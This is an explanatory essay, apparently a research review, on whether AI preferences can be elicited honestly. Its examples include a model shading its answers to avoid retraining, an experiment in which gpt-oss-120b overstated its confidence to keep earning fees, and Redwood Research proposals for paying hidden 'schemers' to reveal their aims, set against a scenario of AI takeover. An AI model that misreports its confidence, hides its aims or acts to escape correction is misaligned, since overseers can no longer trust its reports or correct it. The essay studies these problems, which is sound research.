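Carrying out the choice is not enough if the answer has other effects. Suppose that answer $a$ leads to an outcome worth $u(a)$ to the model with probability $q$, and also affects its later training or use in a way worth $t(a)$. A model that maximises utility gives the answer with the highest

$$q\,u(a) + t(a).$$

When a question is hypothetical, $q$, the chance that the model gets the task it picks, is zero, so only the side effect of its answer counts. Suppose a model would rather write poems than check invoices, a difference worth 1 to it, but expects that admitting this will lead to retraining, which it counts as a loss of 0.2. It answers honestly only if it thinks $q$ is above 20%.

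For forecasters with a stake in the decision, Boutilier proposed subtracting their private benefit, which requires knowing how large it is. A developer could instead promise not to train on the model's answers. If the model believes the promise, it has no reason to choose answers for their effect on training. Neither remedy helps if training has taught the model which answers raters reward. Claude Opus 5's remark about independence could be an accurate report or a learned phrase, and changing the payoffs would not change a learned phrase.

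### When stated confidence wins work

Outsiders can check a model's stated confidence in a way that they can't check its stated wishes. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can do a task herself at a cost of 50 cents or pay an agent 10 cents to try. A finished task is worth a dollar to her, so she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows whether its chance is 85% or 15%, reports one of the two, and keeps the fee even if it fails. The user and the agent play two rounds.

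Honesty is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate and collect the fee without losing her trust.

Arghal and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. It claimed 85% on 56% of the hard tasks and reported the chance honestly on 98% of the easy ones. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence was 10 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers simply asked, and 19 points above in the game. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 29 points to 14 in the game, which made its reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

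By one calculation, a user who trusts an agent's exaggerated reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. Learning how the agent exaggerates would let her recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest comes from information that the exaggeration removed from the reports.

The prompt told the model that it was "strategic" and should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that a model given this goal will overstate its confidence, but not that models adopt the goal unprompted. It also covers only one model. Other ways of asking the question raised the loss to as much as 85%.

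The incentive would change if the agent earned 40 cents for a success and lost 60 cents for a failure. Its expected pay in a single round would then be $p - 0.6$ dollars, where $p$ is its chance of success, and this is positive exactly when the user should delegate. However, the user in Arghal and colleagues' paper cannot set those terms, and those terms would work only on an agent that minds losing 60 cents.

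### Paying an AI system to disclose its aims

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering AI systems something of value for revealing aims that conflict with their developers'. A "schemer" is a model that secretly works against the people who run it. In the motivating scenario, a company deploys a schemer that never attempts a takeover because it would probably be caught. The company learns nothing, and in December 2028 deploys a stronger misaligned model that does take over. A deal with the first model might have prevented this.

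A model strong enough to take over has little reason to accept a reward for revealing its preferences, but a weaker one may have no better option. Suppose a weaker model values control of the world at 100 and thinks it has a 2% chance of gaining control if it stays hidden. It should then prefer a promised reward worth 5 if it thinks the promise is more than 40% likely to be kept.

The reward could be cheap if the model is risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that about 10 cents a day might be enough. If a small payment gives a model half the utility of controlling everything, it would prefer rebellion only if the odds of success were better than even. Small promises are also easier to believe, because keeping them costs people little and lets them build up a long record of paying. The trend towards risk neutrality in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark counts against this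 plan, although choices over hypothetical tokens are weak evidence about what a scheming model would do.

Promises to an AI system are hard to make credible. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control a model's memories and inputs, so the model can hardly check whether an offer is real. Researchers make their offers less credible each time they test a model with one they don't intend to honour. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses starting with small, repeated offers that developers honour. Legal rights might also help. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the legal scholar Peter Salib favours letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as corporations do.

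It is also unclear what would work as an incentive, because a model can consistently choose an outcome and still not work harder to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was attached to each entry compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries for one it ranked low. Entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of the time. They also did worse work when winning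 would fund something harmful.

Early tests of actual deals support the same conclusion. *Making deals with AIs* (Finlinson and West, 2025) set up a tournament with a bounty to begin making simple deals with current models. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a later project by an independent researcher, offered models incentives for finding misalignment and reports that their auditing did not improve. We can infer little about scheming models from these results, because a model with no hidden aims has none to reveal in a deal.

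Such a model could still make something up. Suppose 1% of models are misaligned, 80% of those would confess for a reward, and 10% of the rest would falsely confess to get it. Then only about 7% of confessions would be true. One suggestion in the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* is to offer a small reward for an admission and a larger one for convincing evidence, though a misaligned model may not have any evidence. An invented preference is even harder to detect than a false confession. A developer could require the model to give up something else to get what it asks for, but that reveals a preference only if the model values what it gives up.

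### The case that there is nothing to find

On one view, a language model has no preferences of its own. It can produce many characters, and the prompt determines which one answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the deployment setting, as this view would predict. Consistent answers would not refute the view, because training could produce a consistent character without anything mattering to the model. If the view is right, no payment rule can make the model's answers honest, because it has no preferences for them to match.

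Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, add that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. The harder test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements, mostly adapted from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. This gave 3,000 series for each model, in which the model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how many series passed:

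| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small dip fails a series, so these figures may understate the models' coherence. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' choices against six standard axioms and found that the order of their preferences is fairly stable but the intensity is not. A stable order would be enough to decide which of two tasks to give a model. Certainty equivalents and exchange rates between lives depend on intensity, so they are the least reliable figures.
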